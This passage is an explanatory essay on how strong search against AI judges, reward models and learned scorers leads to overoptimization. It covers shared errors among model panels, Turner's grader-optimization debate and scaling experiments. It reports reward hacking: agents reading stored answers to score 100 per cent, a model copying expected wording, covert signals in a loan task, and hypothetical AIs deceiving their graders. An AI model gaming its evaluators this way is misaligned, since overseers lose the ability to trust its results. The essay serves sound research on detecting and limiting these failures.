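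If they do that, they may not need secrecy. Ederer and colleagues limit the employer to simple pay formulas, but acknowledge that an employer who could use any formula could publish one that gives the worker the same incentives at lower cost. They prefer the coin toss because such a formula would be complicated and hard for workers to understand. That would not be a problem for a planning system. The city could announce that a plan's score is the lowest of its three ratings. Even a system with complete information about all three engineers would then gain nothing by fooling only two of them.

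### Panels and shared errors

Requiring all three engineers to approve a plan works much the same way. Suppose each engineer wrongly approves one plan in 10,000. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly approve only one plan in a trillion, and a search of a million plans will almost certainly not include one.

Now suppose that a tenth of each engineer's errors are common to all three, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook, which doesn't cover drains. One plan in 100,000 then fools the whole panel, and a search of a million plans finds about ten. If those ten score as far above the rest as the bad drains did, the system will almost certainly propose one of them. About 100 of the million plans would have fooled a single engineer, so the panel reduces the number by a factor of ten, whereas a panel with independent errors would have reduced it by a factor of a hundred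 million. A fourth engineer who learned from the same textbook would barely help.

For AI judges, a tenth may be too low. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Each model was wrong on about a third of the items, so roughly a sixth of an average model's errors were shared by all nine. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if the judges had been independent.

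Kohli converts the correlation between judges into a number of effective votes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2, and no number of judges is worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In the noisy-ratings case from earlier, where one engineer comparing 10,000 plans overrates the winner by 2.7, averaging nine independent engineers would cut this to 0.4. Nine engineers as alike as these models would cut it only to 1.5.

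Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Two models from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers, and the most similar pair was one model from Anthropic and one from Google. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member alone 71.8 per cent. On two similar datasets, the best member clearly beat the panel.

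People disagree on many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent, assuming the annotators were interchangeable. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and they may be more alike or less alike. Nobody in this experiment searched for sentences that would fool the judges, so its figures describe how common shared errors are without such a search.

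### Ensembles under search

Researchers have tested how panels of evaluators perform under optimization by combining several learned scorers into an ensemble. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tried two cautious ways to combine the scores: taking the lowest, or taking the average and subtracting a penalty when the scorers disagree. They concluded that ensembles reduce overoptimization, but they used artificially generated preferences.

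Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and were less optimistic. They trained a language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which also changed the text sample. They then trained each copy five separate times on human judgements, producing 25 scorers for each task and model size. All 25 did about equally well on ordinary test data.

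The differences between scorers appeared once a search used them to choose outputs. When two scorers from different original copies each picked the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time. Scorers from other copies rated the winning summary much lower than the scorer that picked it did, while scorers from the same copy still rated it too high.

Ensembles of five scorers did better than single scorers, and the more diverse ensembles did best. The table gives the share of selected summaries that a larger scorer preferred to the original model's summaries.

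| Who picks the summary | Share preferred |
|---|---|
| One scorer | 85.3% |
| Five scorers from the same original copy | 87.3% |
| Five scorers from different original copies | 90% |

In reinforcement learning, which moved the model much further from where it started, the larger scorer's rating sometimes fell while the score used for training kept rising. This happened most with single scorers and least with the diverse ensembles.

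Even the scorers in the diverse ensembles shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers people had preferred. Summaries doubled in length and copied far more from the source. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong. Every scorer in the ensemble gave these habits high scores. The researchers suggest that scorers extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs are unlike anything in their training data, so their agreement there is little evidence that the output is good.

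Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nothing computed from a panel's own scores can reveal an error that the whole panel shares, so rules that look for disagreement cannot detect one. For any set of ratings, raising each plan's supposed true value by some amount and lowering every judge's error on it by the same amount leaves the ratings unchanged. If three engineers rate a bridge plan at 82, 81 and 83, the plan may be worth 82, or it may be worth 35 if all three overlooked a drainage problem.

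Only outside evidence, such as an inspection of old bearings, can settle whether the whole panel shares an error. A stronger judge is a poor substitute because, when it disagrees with the panel, either could be wrong. Afrin and Shihab compared two such reference judges and found that their rankings correlated moderately on school mathematics problems (0.42) but negatively on open-ended questions (−0.21).

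They also had five judges pick from 32 attempts at each of 120 mathematics problems. About 37 per cent of the problems had a correct answer among the attempts. Choosing by the panel's average score found a correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems, compared with 7.5 per cent for the best single judge. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores reliably beat the plain average. The model that wrote the attempts was very weak, so these differences come from only a handful of problems. Averaging reduced the panel's overconfidence in its choice more than it improved the choice.

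### Secret criteria and new reviewers

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a form of adversarial Goodhart in which the agent chooses its approach after seeing the regulator's measure. Suppose the city's form gives points for a coating with a long warranty. A manufacturer can attach a long warranty to the coating it most wants to sell, and the city's high-scoring plans will tend to include that coating. If the city chooses its criteria after the plans are in, the manufacturer doesn't know in advance which feature to offer.

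Secrecy also lets an engineer have more criteria than she has time to check. She might keep a list of 50 and check five at random, as an exam samples the syllabus. A plan that fails one item then has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. If that failure adds 7 points to the plan's score when she misses it, the system gains 6.3 points on average, so the penalty for being caught has to exceed 63 points to deter the system. The list helps only with flaws she has thought of, so she won't catch a problem with the drains if drains aren't on it.

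*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports results from systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to improve its score on tasks such as reviewing contracts. Some test cases are hidden from the rewriting model, and the controlling program reads only the overall pass rate on them. In the largest set of tests, performance rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones, which suggests the improvement was real. Most of the other hidden sets had four to eight cases, too few to show much.

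He also plants cases that no honest system could pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The idea came from an accident in which agents scored 100 per cent by reading stored answers, when their real ability was 68 per cent. Over about 50 rounds of rewriting, automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes, one of them because of an impossible case. This is one person's account of his own system, with no comparison group.

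Feedback can reveal what a hidden evaluator looks for. When the reviewing model in Wahi's system rejects a change, the rewriting model gets up to three attempts, with the earlier objections in memory. Wahi concedes that a change accepted on the third try may be better, or may just be better tailored to that reviewer. Using a new reviewer for each attempt would make the earlier objections less useful, but, as with the lottery, it would also give a bad plan more chances to reach a reviewer it fools.

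Rotating evaluators over the longer term can also help because a newcomer may notice what everyone before her missed. But she may need a different background, since new engineers from the same school would probably approve the same drains. Results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest why this matters. When they trained summarizers by reinforcement learning, they measured more damage with a judge model that had never seen the preference data than with a larger scoring model trained on it.

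### Costs to honest planners

Unpredictable reviewers also cause problems for honest contractors. Suppose each engineer wrongly rejects one sound plan in ten, independently of the others. If approval must be unanimous, a panel of three rejects 27 per cent of sound plans, and a panel of nine rejects 61 per cent. If reviewers are chosen by lottery, two contractors can submit the same plan and get different answers. The contractor whose plan is rejected has a fair complaint, and the city can't answer it fully without disclosing the criteria it wanted to hide.

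Wahi's system shows how this can happen even between programs. Its written rules allowed the rewriting model up to three new examples per change, but a separate automatic check rejected any change with more than one. The model wasn't given the lower limit, and two changes were rejected because of this mismatch.

Coin-toss schemes also expose the worker to more risk than necessary, and a worker who bears more risk needs higher pay. Ederer and colleagues show that for any such scheme, an openly stated scheme can produce the same total effort with less risk to the worker. The coin toss is worth the extra pay only if the worker knows something the employer doesn't, dislikes risk enough to change his behaviour, and does work in which balanced effort matters to the employer. Contractors who compete with a planning system need this extra pay, though the system itself does not.

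Varying or hiding the evaluators also makes feedback less useful. Suppose engineers' standards differ by a standard deviation of 10 points, and a contractor wants to know whether a redesign worth 5 points is an improvement. If one engineer rates both versions, her personal standard cancels out and the difference is clear immediately. If a different engineer rates each version, the contractor needs about 32 ratings of each before the difference is twice its standard error. Hiding a reviewer's name and reasons makes it harder to fit plans to her blind spots, but also harder to learn from her where she is right. Exam boards reduce this problem by publishing old papers. A city could likewise release last year's criteria, as long as it can keep writing new ones that test the same things.

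## The case against motivating AI by evaluations at all

Whether the city uses three engineers, a unanimous panel or a secret checklist, the planning system still aims for a high rating. Alex Turner thinks this aim is the mistake. In a series of essays begun in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, he argued that a system with this aim will look for ways to fool its evaluator, however good the evaluator is.

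### Grader-optimization

Turner's usual example is an AI that should make as many diamonds as possible. It has an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If training works perfectly, the actor tries only to get the highest possible grades and doesn't care about diamonds themselves. It will propose a good diamond factory if that earns the top grade, but it would rather propose a plan that makes no diamonds and misleads the grader into predicting a trillion of them. Turner calls this grader-optimization, meaning that the actor's main or only goal is to increase the grader's output.

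This problem can arise without the actor tampering with anything. The grade could be the rating Albert Einstein would give the plan if he thought about it for a while, and he doesn't have to be alive. The actor then looks for a plan that the Einstein it imagines would rate highly, and exploiting his weak points is as useful for this as appealing to his good judgement.

Making the evaluator wiser doesn't change the AI's aim of getting a high evaluation. Turner imagines people who spend 5,000 years, with AI help, estimating how many diamonds a plan would make. He expects that some long sequence of actions would impair their thinking and get them to write down a huge number. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers. If he still felt unsure, he would return an error without looking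 at the plan. Turner answered that any procedure that isn't perfectly robust gets hacked. However, a plan can't hack an evaluator who never reads it, although Dai's caution may also leave useful plans unread.

Turner thinks the problem would arise even for easy goals such as petting dogs, planting flowers or moving a single strawberry. He expects a superintelligent actor that searches a large space of real-world plans to exploit the grader every time. He concludes that the complexity of human values can't explain why grading is so hard.

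He also doubts Christiano's hope that evaluators can keep up with the systems they judge. He argues that even if checking a plan is usually easier than producing one, it isn't when the producer knows how the checker works and wants only a high grade. He was about 95 per cent confident that developers will not train a grader that is secure against actors of comparable intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident that this would hold even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor. He gave no calculation for either figure.

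### Two children

Turner compares two ways a mother might reform a son who has been getting into trouble at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well, which produces what Turner calls evaluation-child, or make him care about working hard and behaving well, which produces value-child. At first the two children act alike.

Evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting his model of how his mother would rate them. As he gets to know her better, he learns that she has a crush on his gym teacher and, without noticing, rates him higher for time spent near the teacher. He works a little less and spends more time around the gym. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes his model of her return a rating of 10 million, when a good day's work earns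 8 or 9. Value-child's mother has the same weaknesses, but he has no reason to exploit them.

Value-child still makes plans. On his first day back at school, his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about it in his maths lesson and learn less, so he walks off to ask a classmate about the homework. He chose this plan because he preferred the future in which he learns more, and he was not looking for a plan that he would later rate as hard-working.

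If a planning system designs a bridge to win an engineer's approval, it can gain from knowing that she never checks drains. That knowledge doesn't help a system that aims at a sound bridge, which will keep salty water off the bearings if it knows that the water corrodes steel. If neither system knows this, both may propose drains that let the water reach the bearings.

### Uses of grading that Turner accepts

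Turner objects to making an AI that is motivated by evaluations, but he doesn't object to several other uses of grading. For example, developers might grade an AI during training by giving it a reward of +1 whenever it touches a diamond. The reward changes how the AI makes decisions, but the AI doesn't have to end up seeking reward, and Turner accepts using a grader to produce an AI that cares about diamonds. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues that robust grading is extremely hard and also unnecessary, because it is easy to describe plausible courses of training that don't depend on it.

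Weighing a few plans is fine too. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer. He would become one if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate most fun.

A grader can also be safe if it approves only plans that people wrote down in advance. One correspondent suggested a score of 1 for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 for every other plan. Turner agreed that nothing could fool this grader, but optimizing for its score can only produce a plan that people already had. His claim is about plans they could not have specified themselves. He also expects little trouble of this kind from approval-directed agents that choose among a few actions.

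### Why he objects to the word "Goodhart"

Turner grants that "Goodhart" may describe the result accurately, but he thinks the label hides how it happens. He imagines two diamond fanatics, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. He expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds, but he doesn't expect this of an AI that aims at evaluations of diamonds. All three goals differ from some ideal love of diamonds. Anyone who explains the outcomes by calling one proxy closer than another still has to explain, step by step, what the AI does differently.

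His own explanation is that people's values guide their search for plans, whereas a grader-optimizer's search works against the grader. A person's liking for sweets might consist of thousands of small influences on her decisions, such as a tendency to reach for a sweet when she sees one or to salivate at the word when she is hungry. If she lost one of these, she would still like sweets and wouldn't start pursuing a flawed substitute. A grader under a strong search has much less room for error, because a single badly overrated plan can ruin the result.

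Turner also appeals to an existing AI safety design rule, the non-adversarial principle, under which designers should not build a computation that tries to harm them, even if they expect to contain it. Nobody builds a toaster with one element that heats the bread and another that cools it. Grader-optimization creates a similar conflict, in which the actor looks for the grader's mistakes while the grader tries to avoid them, and this at best wastes computing power.

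He expects a capable planner with its own values to avoid the waste by thinking about how it thinks. Suppose a diamond-valuing AI could simulate a malicious superintelligence that would persuade it to rate a worthless plan extremely highly. The AI can predict beforehand that running the simulation would lead to fewer diamonds, so it doesn't run it. Charles Foster, commenting on the first essay, made a similar point about a program that generates every plan and takes the top-rated one. The program predicts the results of carrying out each plan, but not the results of choosing plans this way.

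In the hidden-flaw case, the expected value of the chosen plan peaked when the system compared about 30 plans. A system that wanted the highest rating would compare as many as it could, while one that wanted a sound bridge would stop at about 30 if it knew how often its ratings were badly wrong. But, like the engineer, it may have no way to learn how often that happens. Wanting a sound bridge gives it a reason to look for its errors, but it may not find them.

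Turner accepts this limit. A correspondent who goes by tailcalled suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that surgery would make him more hard-working, and die when a friend operates on his brain. Turner agreed that value-child could make this mistake. He claims only that value-child isn't looking for such mistakes.

### Are good values easier to instil than good graders are to build?

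Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, accepted that a system might trick its evaluator, but asked what the alternative was. Nearly every proposal he finds promising uses information from people about what is good to influence which plans the AI selects. If something goes wrong in that process, strong selection favours plans that are off target. Value-child's mother also has to instil her values somehow, and she might get a son who values challenges that require hard work. He would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades.

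Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect, for the same reason that a person can lose one of her responses to sweets and still like them. Shah thought this missed the likely failure. Trainers who mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones will reward the plan that produced it, and the AI may come to value pictures of diamonds. Or they might reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, and the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz. The AI would pursue either value with all its intelligence. Turner's example does not answer this objection, because it shows that a value can survive losing a part, not that training will instil the intended value.

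One commenter defended Turner by arguing that a grader-optimizer needs both an actor that really aims at the grades and a grader that the actor can't fool, while a system with its own values needs only the right values. Shah replied that trainers who misjudge the system's plans will reward the wrong ones, so they can instil the right values only if they judge plans accurately, in which case they already have a robust grader. He called this argument loose, since an 80 per cent solution to judging plans might be good enough for instilling values, while a grader-optimizer needs one that is better than 99 per cent.

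The two designs also differ in how long the grader has to be reliable. Trainers who instil a value have to judge well during training, but a grader-optimizer keeps searching for the grader's mistakes after it has become far more capable. Shah answered that a system with good values can also go wrong as it gets smarter. He expects that if people could edit their own brains, several would destroy themselves through carelessness. A good grader, by contrast, would reject plans that greatly increase the AI's intelligence without improving the grader to match. That would help only if the grader could recognize such a plan when the AI had a strong incentive to disguise it.

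By the end, Shah and the commenter nearly agreed. The commenter conceded that it wasn't obvious which design was more promising, but still preferred instilled values, because a grader-optimizer stays safe only while some outside restraint holds and isn't itself motivated to keep that restraint in place. Shah said he would take the grader-optimizer if he had to choose, because people don't know exactly what they want an AI to value and may prefer one that follows a process they like, such as doing some scientific work and nothing else.

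In a separate exchange, Turner guessed at how he and Shah saw the difficulty of each step:

| | Turner, AI that aims at grades | Turner, AI with its own values | Shah, AI that aims at grades | Shah, AI with its own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI the intended aim | Very, very hard | Moderate to hard | Hard | Hard |
| Making that aim lead to good results | Extremely hard | Hard | Very hard | Hard |

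The choice may matter less for current research than the table suggests. Shah said he would also use debate, AI-assisted oversight and inspection of a model's internals to instil values, and that most AI systems in the near to medium term would probably have direct goals even if developers trained them with such methods. Turner agreed that these methods produce systems with direct goals, but he still thought that researchers thinking in terms of grader-optimization would waste time trying to build graders that nothing can exploit. He is therefore mainly warning developers about what to aim for, not predicting that training by human feedback will produce evaluation-child.

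### Every planner rates its plans

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never learn and that face an enormous range of plans. People also rate their own plans, by something like a feeling that an idea is good, and it is almost a tautology that they do what they feel motivated to do. A hedonist, by contrast, thinks about how to get that good feeling and does whatever will produce it. Byrnes thought Turner had confused ordinary motivation with hedonism.

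Turner said he couldn't find a point on which they disagreed. After more discussion, he attributed the disagreement to unclear writing and clarified that he did not mean all "optimization that includes a grader". This settles the objection for ordinary planning, because only the hedonist is a grader-optimizer in Turner's sense.

Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with an empty plan and draws five possible changes to it. It keeps a change if its model predicts that the changed plan will produce more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Shah pointed out that this looks like an ordinary search for a plan that scores highly on a diamond-rating function, and asked why it didn't count as grader-optimization. Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction.

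Turner's best answer was that training shapes which plans an AI comes up with. An AI rewarded in training for raising a grader's output will tend to come up with plans such as studying how the grader works, while one rewarded for making diamonds will tend to come up with plans about diamonds. Similarly, an animal welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans, as well as judging plans differently. Shah didn't dispute this, but he noted that everything now depended on the history of training, which Turner's comparison of the two designs had left out. Shah wanted a definition that covered approval-directed agents, excluded Turner's program, and explained why only the systems it covered would probably end in disaster, but Turner's attempts did not provide one.

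The definition matters because a program that draws 100,000 bridge plans and picks the one it rates soundest, by its own flawed estimate, will almost certainly choose one with bad drains, whether or not anyone would describe it as caring about bridges. Turner answered that a planner with good values wouldn't search this way. Dai worried that such a planner would lose a fair competition to an AI that came as close as possible to picking the best of all plans. Turner thought the opposite, because a system that considers every plan must also spend effort protecting its judgement from the worst of them.

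### Where the conflict goes

Byrnes also argued that Turner's design avoids a conflict within the AI but leaves one between the AI and its programmer, whom the description of the design omits. Both want diamonds, but if the AI's concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's, she will see it exploiting loopholes, while by its own standard it has found a clever new way to make diamonds.

In answer to a similar point, Turner argued that if he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child doesn't look for plans that exploit the difference. Likewise, an AI that values paperclips is dangerous because it takes resources that people need, not because it looks for places where its values differ from theirs. This is a good reply to the claim that every mismatch makes the AI look for people's mistakes. It is less reassuring about results, since a system with a wrong idea of what makes a bridge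 sound can produce a bad bridge without fooling anyone. But the engineer's review is more reliable in that case, because the system did not choose the plan for its chance of passing.

Conflict can also arise inside the system. Shah imagines a diamond-making AI that could save energy by letting some impurities into its diamonds. Because it runs fleets of factories, even a 0.001 per cent saving matters, so it spends time working out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. One could say its search for savings is also a search for errors in its concept of a diamond. Turner replied that this agent wants to avoid such errors, whereas a grader-optimizer seeks them out. Shah thought that any system able to reflect on its standards, including one that aims at grades, would want to avoid mistakes in them.

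Turner himself gave an example of conflict between a person's values. Someone's taste for luxury might lead them to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase helps the economy, so that they also want to buy it out of concern for others. He expected this kind of motivated reasoning to disappear once an agent was smart enough to resolve such conflicts among its values.

Dai was less confident that intelligence protects people from their own bad ideas. He thought many destructive religions and ideologies came from people who were honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might run into at least as many dangerous ideas. Turner said this made him think such ideas were more common than he had assumed, but he didn't think it justified grader-optimization. Another commenter expected mature agents to work out what their many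 small motives are for, and then to pursue that as a single explicit goal. For example, a kind person with habits such as cheering people up and not killing might reason his way to utilitarianism and from there to well-meant extremism. If this is right, the tolerance for imperfect values that Turner describes may end once the agent finishes reasoning.

### Telling the two kinds of system apart

Evaluation-child and value-child behave alike while they are young, so a developer can't tell from a good training record which one she has. She needs cases where getting a good grade and doing the task well require different behaviour. The commenter who defended Turner used the video game CoinRun as an example. An agent that always finds the coin at the right-hand end of a level may have learned to go to the coin or just to go right, and a developer can find out which by moving the coin.

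The city could try something similar by telling the system that, for one batch of plans, the reviewer will ignore drainage. A system that aims at approval would have no reason to spend money on good drains, while one that aims at sound bridges would spend it anyway. The test fails if the system suspects that someone will check the drainage after all. Turner's remarks suggest another test, offering the system the plan with the highest possible rating and seeing whether it wants to carry it out unread. A grader-optimizer would want to, while an agent that valued diamonds might be curious about the plan but would have no strong wish to use it.

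Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are only partial evidence on this. In the loan task of Farquhar and colleagues, the system sent covert signals about nationality, and Wahi's agents read stored answers. Both behaviours could come from aiming at the grade or from a habit that happened to earn reward, and Turner's argument depends on which explanation is right. A habit that earned reward under one grader may be useless under the next, whereas a system that aims at grades would look for the new grader's weaknesses. Researchers could test this by changing the grading rule after training, telling the system the new rule, and checking whether its behaviour shifts to suit it without further training.

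## Whether true quality falls as search against learned preferences gets harder

Researchers can measure how a system's choices change as selection for high scores gets stronger, whatever the system aims at. Pessimists about plan approval predict that true value will eventually fall. Optimists can accept this and still hope that the fall comes only after the search has found most of the good plans. Nearly all the measurements use learned scorers, because paying people to judge thousands of candidates for every question would cost too much.

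### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the first systematic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid the cost of human labels, they replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They recorded which answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs, and used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score and scored the same answers with the gold model.

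They measured search strength by the distance d that optimization moves the system from its starting point, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d is about 1.2 when N is 10, 1.9 when N is 100 and 3.2 when N is 60,000. If R is the gain in gold score, the curves they fitted were

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

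Here α sets how fast early optimization improves the answers, and β sets how fast the improvement erodes. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score under best-of-N would peak at an N of about 150 and fall back to its starting level at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of an experiment up to N = 60,000.

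Plain noise wouldn't produce this decline, as the noisy-ratings case showed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, which occur when optimization moves answers away from those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true until they get too long. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimization against them did less damage.

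Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. An optimized language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy about as much as one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but the researchers tried only two sizes, and they thought neither model was powerful enough to manipulate a scorer deliberately.

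The main limitation is that the gold model's score counts as the truth by definition, so the experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. If the gold model stood in for the city engineer, the plan with the bad drains would count as a success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the setup might not carry over to real people because reward models tend to resemble each other.

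### Later measurements

Quality also declines without a separate scorer, when developers train a language model directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures quality under such methods by how often GPT-4 prefers the answers. The reinforcement learning formula fits these results well, but so does a simple quadratic in d, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the decline.

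Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to test how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons that train the proxy. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and N up to 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log M. If it were strictly proportional, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about a quarter. They also proved a limit of this form for a simplified model, in which the useful amount of KL divergence grows with log M. For best-of-N, this means that N can usefully grow roughly in step with M.

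The slow growth matters more than the exact formula, since a curve in log M fitted the smallest proxies about as well. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their law with human preferences.

Quality need not rise and then fall as N grows. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible outcomes: quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. They claim to prove that there is never more than one turning point, whatever the true measure of quality, which seems too broad. If the top 1 per cent of plans by score are bad but the top 0.001 per cent are excellent, quality can rise, fall and rise again. For simpler relations between score and quality, Khalaf and colleagues give an algorithm that a developer with true scores for a sample of outputs can use to find the peak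 and stop there. The city engineer has no source of true scores, so cannot use it.

A score can also rise sharply while quality stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes one change to a model's instructions in Wahi's system. The model's score for how well its stated reasons matched the expected ones rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but it had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

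### Planning against human preferences

The systems in all of these experiments optimized text. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested planning itself, using simulated robots that search for movements a learned scorer rates highly.

Their planner starts from a cloned policy, a controller trained to imitate recorded behaviour. This policy serves as the reference distribution. For the robot arm, the policy learned from ten scripted demonstrations. At every step, the planner generates 256 noisy variations on the movement the policy would make over the next 20 steps. A scorer rates each variation, and the planner averages them, giving higher-scoring ones more weight. The robot carries out only the first action of this average, and then the planner starts again from the new position.

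The temperature λ controls search strength. Each variation's weight is proportional to e^(score/λ), so a low λ puts nearly all the weight on the few highest-scoring variations. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 gentle search and λ = 0.01 hard search. As λ approaches zero, planning reduces to best-of-N selection over plans.

The scorer is a small neural network that learns from comparisons between pairs of short clips. For each of two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the researchers used 2,000 comparisons from an existing crowd-sourced set. For the arm tasks, such as opening a drawer and sliding a plate, a program that knew the true reward made noisy comparisons. The two researchers also compared some drawer and plate clips themselves without knowing which had the higher reward, and could answer "can't tell".

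The true return is the simulator's own reward summed over a run. The planner used the true simulator to predict the effects of its movements, so its predictions had no physics errors. On the cheetah task, a planner that scored plans with the true reward got 980, against 412 for the cloned policy, so search could improve on that policy.

| Task and comparisons | Cloned policy | True reward, hard search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search |
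|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 from a crowd | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, 2,000 from a crowd | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 from a program | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer, 300 from a person | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Plate, 500 from a program | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

The worst loss was 76 per cent, on the drawer task with human comparisons. Hard search opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, whereas the cloned policy opened it in 10 of 10. Under hard search, the robot ended up pulling at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle. This happened with the most accurate scorer the researchers trained, which had matched 97 per cent of the human comparisons they held back to test it. On hopper, part of the loss comes from the planner, which looks only 20 steps ahead and so doesn't account for the robot falling over later. Hard search therefore does badly there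 even with the true reward.

The point at which quality began to fall varied by task. Bakshi and Bose found that the gain on each task roughly followed ad − bd², the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve. On the walking tasks, quality rose at first and peaked at a distance d of about 1, which best-of-N reaches when N is between 6 and 10. On the drawer and plate tasks, it fell from the start. With more comparisons from the program, the initial slope on the drawer task rose, turning positive at about 1,200. With 2,000 comparisons, hard search scored 948 on the drawer task, beating the cloned policy, but its score on the plate task still fell to 319.

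Search does not always do harm. On a fifth task, opening a window, hard search beat no search at every number of comparisons, scoring between 375 and 392 compared with 295. Random changes to the movement did little damage there, and the scorer was good enough to pick out changes that helped. Human comparisons did not always do worse than the program's. On the plate task, 300 human comparisons led to a score of 1,066 under hard search, while the program's comparisons of the same pairs led to 499.

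These results come from a manuscript submitted for publication, and most conditions had only 10 runs. The scorers were small networks, and all the tasks were simulated. The human comparisons on the arm covered two tasks and came only from the two researchers. The researchers say they used Claude, an AI model, for the experiment code, derivations and writing, and reviewed all of it. Two checks suggest that the main effect does not depend on the simulator or on this type of scorer. Learned scorers still lost under harder search when the planner used a learned model of the physics. A scorer that used camera images matched held-back comparisons about as well as the original (0.87 against 0.88), but hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

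### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The usual check on a scorer is its accuracy on comparisons it did not train on. For the human-labelled drawer scorer, this check left out the cases that mattered most. The person had answered "can't tell" on 55 of the 300 pairs. To see whether those pairs explained the failure, Bakshi and Bose trained new scorers on the same clips, ordered by true return:

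| Pairs used to train the scorer | Drawer opened under hard search |
|---|---|
| All 300 | 6 of 10 runs |
| 245, after dropping 55 at random | 6 of 10 runs |
| 245, after dropping the 55 "can't tell" pairs | 0 of 10 runs |

The scorer therefore failed because it never learned to rank the close pairs, which a planner needs in order to choose among 256 variations on one movement. Testing the scorer against a person's verdicts can't reveal this because there are no verdicts on those pairs.

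The researchers found a second reason when they checked how well scorers ranked the planner's own candidates. One drawer scorer, trained on 500 of the program's comparisons, matched 88 per cent of held-out comparisons but had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return on the planner's candidates. The hopper scorer, by contrast, had a correlation with true reward of just 0.08 on the recorded data but 0.66 on the candidates. In most tasks where search did harm, the scorer also ranked candidates less accurately in the positions that hard search led to than in those the cloned policy visited.

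The city could make the same mistake if it tested an engineer on pairs of past repairs. Most pairs would be easy to rank, such as a sound deck replacement against a careless patch, so she might get 97 per cent right. That score would be weak evidence that she could rank 10,000 polished variations on one good plan.

Results for language models are milder. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten scorers on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the optimized system was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Accuracy therefore helps predict quality, but proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

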